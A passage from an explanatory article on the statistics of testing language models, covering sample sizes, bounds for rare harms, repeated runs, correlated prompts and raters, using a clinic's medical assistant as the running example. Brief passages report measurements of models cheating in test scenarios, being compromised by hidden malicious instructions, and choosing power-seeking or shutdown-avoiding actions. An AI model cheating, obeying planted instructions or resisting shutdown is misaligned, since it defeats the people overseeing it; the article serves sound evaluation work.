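Separate claims about subgroups are probably the most common reason a test turns out too small. If 30 of the clinic's 300 prompts are about children and one of those is flagged, the exact interval for children runs from 0.1% to 17%, so a claim about children needs its own sample size calculation. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends planning analyses by age, sex, race and ethnicity in advance. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, sensibly withholds a verdict on any slice with fewer than 25 pairs of prompts, and its software reports "insufficient sample" and an interval instead.

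Making many comparisons also raises the number of test cases needed. A team that makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 10 comparisons, it raises the required number of prompts per version from 900 to about 1,530. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

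The correction has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it doesn't report. In the MMLU reanalysis, Chandrahas corrected for all 36 possible pairs of models, not just the 8 pairs of neighbours. The three gaps that were no longer statistically significant after the correction were between 0.8 and 1.3 points.

If the assistant must pass all of five separate tests to be released, the clinic doesn't need to correct for running several tests, because the extra tests don't make a bad release more likely. But if a good assistant has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Each test then needs more prompts to raise a good assistant's chance of passing.

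Looking at the results before the planned end causes a similar problem. If a team checks for significance after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as it finds a difference, its chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences in this case. These are intervals that stay valid however often the team looks, but they are wider than ordinary intervals for the same number of items.

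A team can also plan to stop testing once its estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from AISI that does this. In nine trials of a test with 200 items and 10 runs of each, it cut the number of runs by 57–97% and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. The user chooses how narrow the interval must be. The trials used a width of 5 points, which suits a score near 50% but is too wide for a 1% limit, because the clinic's interval is already narrower than that. The tool stops more cautiously when the estimated rate is below 1%, but none of the nine trials had a rate that low.

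Finally, tuning reduces the number of prompts available for testing. If the developer improves the assistant by studying its answers to 225 of the 300 prompts, only the 75 held-out prompts (25%) count as evidence about the final version. One flag in 75 gives an exact interval from 0.03% to 7.2%. Holding out 300 prompts at that ratio would require 1,200 in total. If the developer then studies failures on the held-out prompts and changes the assistant again, those prompts no longer count as evidence about the new version.

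### Planning the test

Most of the work comes before the first prompt. For the clinic, a reasonable plan would have five steps:

1. Write down the claim. "Fewer than 1% of answers to patients' messages are harmful" is one claim, and "the same is true for children" is another, with its own sample.
2. Choose the smallest difference that matters. McKinney and colleagues advise basing this on what is clinically important. A doctor can say whether a rise from 1% to 1.5% is acceptable, and shouldn't need to see the test results first.
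3. Run a pilot on prompts that won't be in the final test. It shows roughly how often outcomes change between versions and how long labelling takes. Earlier results can help as well. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used 10 earlier systems' results on a coding test to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary if the tasks came from fewer projects, and for most designs came within 3%. A pilot's failure rate is much shakier, so the clinic should plan for a range of rates instead of trusting the 1%.
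4. Simulate the test. The team assumes a true rate, generates thousands of imaginary tests, applies its decision rule to each and counts the wrong decisions. It then repeats this with less favourable assumptions. Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026), in *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, offer a free tool for such simulations. Kotawala checked the paired formula in a similar way, by resampling real results for three pairs of models, and got power within about 3 points of the intended 80%.
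5. Fix the plan. It should state the number of prompts, the decision rule, the type of interval, every comparison and any early looks, and say who may see the final prompts.

The budget may still determine the number of prompts, especially if doctors have to read every answer. If the clinic can afford only 630 prompts, the simulation will show that an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would usually fail the test. The clinic can then find more money, improve the assistant or make a weaker claim before anyone has seen a result.

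## How many clean tests are needed to bound a rare harm?

Suppose the developer improves the assistant and tests it on 300 new prompts, and this time no answer is harmful. The clinic can then calculate how high the true failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

If the assistant fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that it gets through n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

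(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read about an operation with no complications, and gives it for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can only rule out a death rate above about 6%.

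Solving the exact equation for n gives the "no failures" column below. The other columns use the same reasoning, but allow for a few failures:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Tests with no failures | Tests with 1 failure | Tests with 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 7,750 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 77,500 |

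So 300 clean answers would barely support the clinic's 1% claim, with an upper bound of 0.99%. A single harmful answer would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The clinic also can't plan for 299 prompts and add another 174 if it sees one failure, because an assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% would then have two chances to pass, and would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

An assistant needs a true failure rate of about 0.07%, about one-thirteenth of the limit, to have an 80% chance of giving 300 clean answers.

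The 3/n figure is a cautious ceiling rather than a best guess, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such figures compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%. For example, if the clinic checks its 300 answers for ten kinds of harm and finds none, each kind has an upper bound of 1%. These bounds add up to 10%, even though 300 answers without any harm support an overall bound of 1%.

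### A small rate times many patients

Suppose the assistant will answer 2,000 questions a day, or 730,000 a year. A failure rate of 1% would mean 7,300 harmful answers a year, and even 0.01% would mean 73. Whether 73 is tolerable depends on how severe the harm is, which could range from slightly bad advice about a rash to a recommendation of a fatal dose.

To be 95% confident that the assistant will give fewer than one harmful answer a year on average, the clinic would need about 2.2 million clean tests, roughly three times the number of questions it expects in a year. The gap between testing and use is much larger for larger services. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of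 0.01% means 100,000 failures a day.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

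They then asked what someone should believe about a program after watching it run for t₀ hours without failure, if they know nothing else about it. Their answer is that the chance of another t hours without failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it must first run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Counting answers instead of hours gives nearly the same formula, so after 300 clean answers the clinic has a roughly even chance that the next 300 will also be clean. At 2,000 questions a day, the assistant would give those 300 answers in under four hours.

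Finding and fixing failures helps less as testing goes on, because large faults tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely appear. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini present, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait 10 billion hours for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

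Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a month in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many copies in parallel and doesn't have to wait for patients to ask questions. But Butler and Finelli also warned that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. For the clinic, checking takes the most work, and a harmful answer that the AI judge misses would count as a clean test.

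*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure equation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

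The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven about that first distance, but only by carrying passengers. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. That still isn't enough for Waymo to report on fatal crashes separately, but it can report on more common events. By its own calculation, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer serious or fatal ones. The clinic could likewise count wrong doses instead of deaths, as long as it has reason to think that fewer wrong doses would mean fewer deaths.

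### Adding other grounds for confidence

Littlewood and Strigini's even odds apply to someone who knows nothing except the test results. The clinic may know more, for example that a similar assistant has a good record at another clinic, or that a separate program checks every dose before a patient sees it. An assessor can include this knowledge in the prior belief of a Bayesian analysis. But a complete prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. When a test finds no failures, the answer can depend heavily on which prior the assessor picks.

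According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The assessor then updates every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the worst result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) states that this guarantees no other prior that fits the stated beliefs can give a lower confidence.

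Suppose the clinic wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Before testing, its other evidence makes it 80% confident that the rate is at most 0.01%. The worst prior puts that 80% at exactly 0.01% and the remaining 20% just above 0.1%, where an unacceptable assistant is hardest to catch. After n clean tests, the confidence is:

0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

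The clinic's confidence reaches 95% after 1,731 clean tests, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three. Unlike the 95% in the rule of three, this one is a degree of belief about this particular assistant. The clinic needs 830 clean tests if it starts out 90% confident and 3,270 if it starts out 50% confident.

Most of the saving therefore comes from the prior, which has to be based on evidence other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's track record could provide much evidence. If a development method has worked n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the expected chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good releases, the sixth would still have a one-in-seven chance of falling short. They also knew of no convincing way to measure how similar a new program is to an old one, which is a serious problem for an assistant if its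 provider keeps replacing the underlying model.

Clean tests may also fail to raise the clinic's confidence if it believes only that the assistant meets the limit. Suppose the clinic is 80% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%, but has no reason to think it is even lower. The worst prior then puts acceptable assistants exactly at 0.1% and unacceptable ones just above it. Both would pass each test equally often, so the clinic's confidence stays at 80% no matter how many clean tests it runs.

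When tests may be correlated, more clean tests can lower an assessor's confidence in the bound. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this can happen when the prior evidence is weak, because a conservative assessor may come to read a long run of successes as a sign that the system is not quite good enough.

Some statisticians object to this much caution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. On this view, the assessor should state their real beliefs in full, and the clinic should apply any caution when it weighs the consequences of its decision. That seems right for an assessor who has good evidence for a full prior, but a developer that wants to release its product has an incentive to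 choose an optimistic one.

### Testing the risky cases more

The clinic can also learn more from each test by choosing prompts more likely to draw harmful answers. Suppose 2% of patients' messages mention a high-risk drug or a baby's dose, and the assistant gives harmful answers to 4% of these and 0.01% of all other messages. The overall failure rate is 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.01%, or about 0.09%.

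A random draw of 3,000 messages would contain about 60 risky ones and produce about 3 harmful answers. If the clinic instead draws 1,000 risky messages and 2,000 others, it can expect about 40 harmful answers to the risky messages and probably none to the others. Dividing 40 by 3,000 gives 1.3%, which is about 15 times too high, because the test contains far more risky messages than real use does. The clinic has to weight each group by its real share:

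0.02 × 40/1,000 + 0.98 × 0/2,000 = 0.08%

The standard error falls from 0.055 to 0.025 percentage points. A random draw would need about 14,000 messages to do as well.

But the upper bound improves much less. With no failures in 2,000 ordinary messages, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of 0.15% among them, and they make up 98% of the total. The clinic couldn't claim an overall rate below 0.1%, however well it had measured the risky part. A single failure among the ordinary messages would raise the overall estimate from 0.08% to 0.13%. The clinic also needs to know the 2% share reasonably well, because if the true share is 4%, the risky part's contribution to the overall estimate is half what it should be.

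Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are more common than in the real distribution p, and multiplies each failure by p(x)/q(x), the real probability of that input divided by its probability in the test. The average over all inputs drawn, counting non-failures as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate, provided that q can produce every input that could cause a failure.

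Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using small language models with one, two or four layers. They asked how often a model would choose a particular token as its next one when given random text of a defined kind. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

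Importance sampling did best. It used the model's gradients, which show how changing an input would affect the output, to search for inputs that triggered the token. Another approach fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to the rare output. This was less accurate but still beat ordinary sampling, and it doesn't require finding any failures. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting is unrealistic. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and the behaviours people worry about involve much more than one token.

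Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often fails to find any triggering input for the rarest tokens, and then gives an estimate of zero. They propose splitting the rare event into steps, estimating the probability of each step separately, and multiplying the results. A one-in-a-million event might be six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. This method often did better than the best extrapolation method when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The experiments used small models, so the clinic can't yet buy a tool that does this for its assistant.

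### Why an attack's success rate isn't a failure rate

Testers who attack a system also oversample risky inputs, but they usually can't calculate the weights. Suppose a tester writes 500 messages designed to get a dangerous dose out of the assistant, and 200 of them work. The 40% success rate applies only to those 500 messages. If one in a million patient messages is like these, they add 0.4 harmful answers per million messages. If a popular video teaches people the trick, that number could be thousands of times higher.

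Wu and Hilton point out that testers can use any method of attack to estimate rare failures, as long as they can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x). To compute it, the clinic would have to know how likely a patient is to write each exact message.

A low success rate under attack doesn't prove that ordinary use is safe either. Jones and colleagues warn that automated searches can miss a behaviour by looking in the wrong place, or find cases too rare to occur in practice.

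For someone trying to break the safeguards, the number of attempts matters most. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same calculation that underlies the rule of three.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to get information from prompts that haven't yet produced a failure. A single answer only shows whether the model failed that time. A tester can measure how likely a prompt is to produce the bad behaviour by running it many times, or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words. Jones and colleagues call this likelihood the prompt's elicitation probability.

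As the number of prompts grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to grow in a regular way. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces harm 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it 1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so multiplying the number of prompts by ten moved the logarithm a third of the way to zero. If that continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a logarithm of about −3.1, or a probability of 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 will reach about 13%.

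The method fits this pattern to the ten highest-risk prompts in the test. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of prompts. Extreme value theory justifies this approach because it shows that the tails of many distributions follow one of three shapes. The method assumes one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

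In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000. For the highest elicitation probability:

- The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. With 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, this rose to 86%.
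- The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250.
- The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

A factor of 50 is a large error, but many of the probabilities were tiny, and the forecasts were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Forecasts of how many questions would exceed a given risk were better, with errors of roughly a factor of 6 or 7. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment, and found that this chance can be high even when no single question is likely to cause harm.

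Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 questions. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one question would produce harmful information in more than half of its answers. The method also worked on questions without an attacker, where the model had to choose between two actions, one of which would give it more power or keep it from being shut down. The average error there was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

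The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test, and all of them relied on the assumption that questions after release would come from the same distribution as the test questions. Each forecast depends on only ten prompts, so a different sample could change it considerably. The clinic could try the method on its own assistant by running each of the 300 prompts 100 times and judging the 30,000 answers. It could reduce that work by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the ten riskiest.

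## Do repeated runs and similar test cases count as more evidence?

Running each of the 300 prompts 100 times gives the clinic 30,000 answers to the same 300 questions. How much evidence the extra answers add depends on why the assistant fails.

Suppose two assistants each give harmful answers 1% of the time. The first fails every time on 3 of the 300 prompts and never on the others. The second has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt. One run through the prompts would typically produce about 3 flags for either assistant, so the clinic couldn't tell them apart. In a second run, the first assistant would fail on the same 3 prompts, while the second would most likely fail on different ones. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that this matters for repairs, because a developer can target a fixed set of failures but not failures that change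 from run to run.

### What more runs can and can't reduce

The variance of a score has two parts. Call the variance between items B. It measures how much the long-run failure rate differs from prompt to prompt. Call the variance within items W. It measures how much the outcome changes between trials of the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. If a tester draws n prompts at random and runs each one T times, the average result has this variance:

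variance = B/n + W/(nT)

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, whereas repeating the same prompts shrinks only the second. W is zero for the first assistant, so its standard error stays at 0.57 percentage points however often the developer repeats the test. For the second assistant, B is zero, so running each prompt ten times reduces the standard error from 0.57 to 0.18 points, as much as running 3,000 different prompts once each would.

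Most systems are somewhere in between. Miller works through a test where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions and running each once also cuts the variance by half, and it takes half as many runs as running each original question four times.

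For a fixed total number of runs, the second term stays the same, so it is better to spread the runs over more items. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which B is five times W. Running 100 tasks 4 times each then gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. The paper also gives a simpler formula that treats all the runs as independent, but for a claim about new tasks, that formula is too optimistic unless every task is equally hard. The first term disappears only if the clinic wants to know about these 300 prompts and no others.

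Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. In a true/false version of Miller's example, the model then gives its more likely answer every time, so each question becomes a certain pass or a certain fail. This removes the within-question variance, W, but triples the between-question variance, B. *GYROval*, a test of the cultural values in language models, has 225 items and 6,750 answers per model, and at temperature zero the repeated answers hardly vary. *GYROval* (2026) calculates that treating them as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

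### When test cases resemble each other

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, for example by changing the drug or the child's age. If the assistant handles one variant badly, it will probably handle the others badly too. The correlation ρ measures how alike outcomes within such a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different groups, and 1 if they are always the same. For repeated trials of one item, ρ is B/(B + W).

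Suppose each group has m outcomes. The variance of their total includes m separate variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each of them ρ times as large as a variance. The total therefore varies more than it would with independent outcomes, by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a short proof for yes/no outcomes. Dividing the number of outcomes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outcomes that would be equally informative.

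If the clinic's 300 prompts are ten variants of each of 30 templates and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, and the effective sample size is about 81. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of groups divided by ρ, so even a thousand variants of each template would not raise it above 100.

If a developer tests an agent 20 times on each of 50 scenarios and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 1,000 runs then give about as much information as 95 independent runs.

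Measured values of ρ vary enormously:

- *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, from four models with five runs each. Its ρ was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407.
- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance with groups of about 45 questions, each group built from one rule. With a ρ of about 0.9, the whole benchmark is worth about 130 independent questions. For a model that scores 75%, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and three leading models that had seemed close turn out to be statistically inseparable.
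- Qiu found a ρ of 0.74 for maths problems built from the same template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10.
- For coding tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were worth about 26 tasks drawn at random.

Even a modest correlation between test cases can leave a test set too small to support a safety claim. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is big enough to support a claim about a 1% harm rate, which takes 299 clean results. The calculation assumes that the trials are approximately independent. If the 520 requests came in groups of ten with a ρ of 0.1, they would be worth about 274 independent requests, fewer than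 the 299 needed.

Sometimes nobody has recorded which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers the groups from the prompts and finds that widely used benchmarks contain prompts that depend on each other. The clinic could group its own prompts roughly by hand, using the drug and the type of question.

### Calculating an interval for grouped results

Clustered standard errors take the grouping into account without anyone having to estimate ρ first. The tester:

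1. subtracts the overall average from each outcome;
2. adds up these differences within each group;
3. squares each group's total and adds up the squares;
4. takes the square root and divides it by the number of outcomes.

With 3 flags in 300, each clean answer counts as −0.01 and each flag as 0.99. A template with ten clean answers has a total of −0.1, and one with a single flag has a total of 0.9. If the 3 flags come from three different templates, the clustered standard error is 0.55 points, close to the ordinary 0.57. If all 3 come from one template, that template's total is 2.9 and the standard error rises to 0.98 points. In that case, the clinic has found one bad template out of 30 but knows little about how many other kinds of question have the same problem.

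Miller applied the method to real results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

This method needs a fair number of groups. Qiu tested a similar method, which resamples whole groups, on the maths problems. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates but only 85% with 10. For the coding tasks, they contained it 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because differences between projects can't be estimated from a single project. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from a pilot or from earlier systems' results, then multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With this correction, the intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98%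 of the time.

Mixed models describe the variation explicitly. The simplest kind, as Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains, gives each group its own deviation from the overall average. For the clinic, the model might look like this:

log-odds of a harmful answer = overall level + template's deviation + prompt's deviation

The software assumes that each kind of deviation follows a bell curve around zero, and it estimates the width of each curve. It pulls the estimate for each template or prompt towards the average, more strongly where there is less data. To estimate the failure rate for new questions, the tester averages over the whole of each curve, which includes templates and prompts that weren't in the test.

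NIST analysed 22 language models using statistical models of this family, which narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy and showed where the variation came from. The language models scored about 83% on average on two sets of reasoning tasks. Results on "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, varied more from question to question, so extra questions would help more there. Results on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, varied more between runs of the same question, so extra runs would help more.

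The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including the bell curves. With only 3 failures, the clinic can barely check those assumptions, so it should probably report the clustered interval as well.

### What one run shows about one prompt

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs.

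For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often fewer runs matched the majority label of all 20. A single run matched it for 92.5% of requests, three runs for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. Agreement also varied with temperature. A single run matched the majority of five runs at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature.

Some of the instability came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests at temperature zero, and the judge still labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, which may be more or less stable.

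A single run can mislabel 7.5% of prompts without the overall failure rate being off by 7.5 points, because some prompts look worse than they are, others look better, and the average over many prompts is still unbiased. Taking the majority label can make the average worse. An assistant that gave a harmful answer to every prompt 30% of the time would have a failure rate of about zero by majority vote. The clinic should average all its runs to estimate the failure rate, and look at repeated runs of a single prompt to check whether that prompt is safe.

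### Average success, at least one success, or success every time

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of runs. The first always solves the same 70% of tasks, and the second has a 70% chance on every task. If p is the chance of success on one task and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. Averaging over tasks gives:

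| | Average success | At least one success in 5 | Success in all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 70% of tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% chance on every task | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |

The tester can't calculate the other two figures from the average alone. Both require at least k runs of each task. The tester then counts how many of the possible sets of k runs contain at least one success and how many contain only successes.

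Average success is the right figure for predicting totals, such as the number of harmful answers in a year. Success in at least one of k attempts is the right figure when somebody can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, like an attacker or a programmer whose automatic tests reject faulty code. In Larsen's study, among the combinations of request and model that ever led to full compliance, the median expected number of tries was 2. Success in all k attempts is the right figure when nobody checks the work, as with an agent that rebooks patients' appointments overnight.

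Reports don't always make clear whether a success rate is for one attack or several. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of hidden malicious instructions. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the 2.3% as an attack success rate without mentioning the 15 attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, the rates per attack would be about 0.16% and 17%.

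### Agents tested on a few scenarios

A scenario for testing an agent might need a working copy of a clinic's booking system, with invented patients and staff, so developers can't write thousands of such scenarios. Repeated runs are better value when new scenarios are this expensive. If a new scenario costs c times as much as one run, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is √(c × W/B), where W is the variance between runs of the same scenario and B is the variance between scenarios. If c is 25 and W equals B, the most efficient number is five.

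In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also used five runs per task. They tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and on 26 customer service tasks, after dropping 24 others because of errors. Their consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task, averaged over tasks. A task that an agent solves in all five runs or in none scores 1, and a task that it solves in three of the five scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

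Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If ρ is 0.5, these provide about as much information as 43 independent runs, and unlimited repeats of the same tasks would provide no more than 52 would. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values of ρ between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess. A high ρ often helps users, because the agent's results on a task are predictable, but the tester learns less from each repeat.

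Gray Swan's cheating rates come from 25 scenarios. iAfrica reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With one run per scenario, a single case of cheating would give a rate of 4%, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times.

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be explained by Gray Swan's choice of 25 scenarios. But a single unusual scenario could explain nearly all of the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%. A model that cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, and one that always cheats in that scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The order of the two worst models is also uncertain. If ρ is 0.5, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, however many times Gray Swan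 runs the 25 scenarios. Comparing the two models scenario by scenario might show which is worse, but that requires the results for each scenario.

A different set of scenarios gives different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, on which Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78%. Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Grok on both tests, but neither percentage measures how often the models cheat in ordinary use. Even a model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios might cheat in up to 11% of similar ones.

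## Who should label the outputs, and how many raters does each one need?

The number of answers counted as harmful depends on who labels them. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took medical conversations, cut off the second half of the user's last message, and tested whether four AI models noticed that something was missing. Two clinicians independently read the same 50 replies. One found 52% of them appropriate and the other 70%, so the failure rate was either 48% or 30%. Labelling more replies would have made the estimate of each clinician's rate more precise, but it would not have resolved their disagreement.

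No human has read the clinic's 300 answers yet. To check whether the AI judge's 3 flags are right, the clinic needs reference labels, which it will treat as correct.

### Making a reference label

A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Write the criteria. An answer might count as harmful if a patient who followed it could take a dangerous dose or miss urgent care. The criteria should also settle borderline cases, such as a correct dose of paracetamol with no warning about cold remedies that contain it too.
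2. Train the raters on a pilot. For *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, three linguists labelled 50 samples. The team then reviewed the disagreements together and refined the guidelines.
3. Have the raters work separately. If two doctors discuss an answer before labelling it, the clinic may get one opinion twice.
4. Settle the disagreements. A third doctor can decide, or the two can talk it through. If the discussion changes the criteria, someone has to go back over the earlier labels.

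The clinic should keep the doctors' original labels as well as the final ones, because the final labels don't show how often the doctors disagreed at first.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two doctors label all 300 answers:

| | Doctor B: harmful | Doctor B: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: harmful | 2 | 4 |
| Doctor A: acceptable | 4 | 290 |

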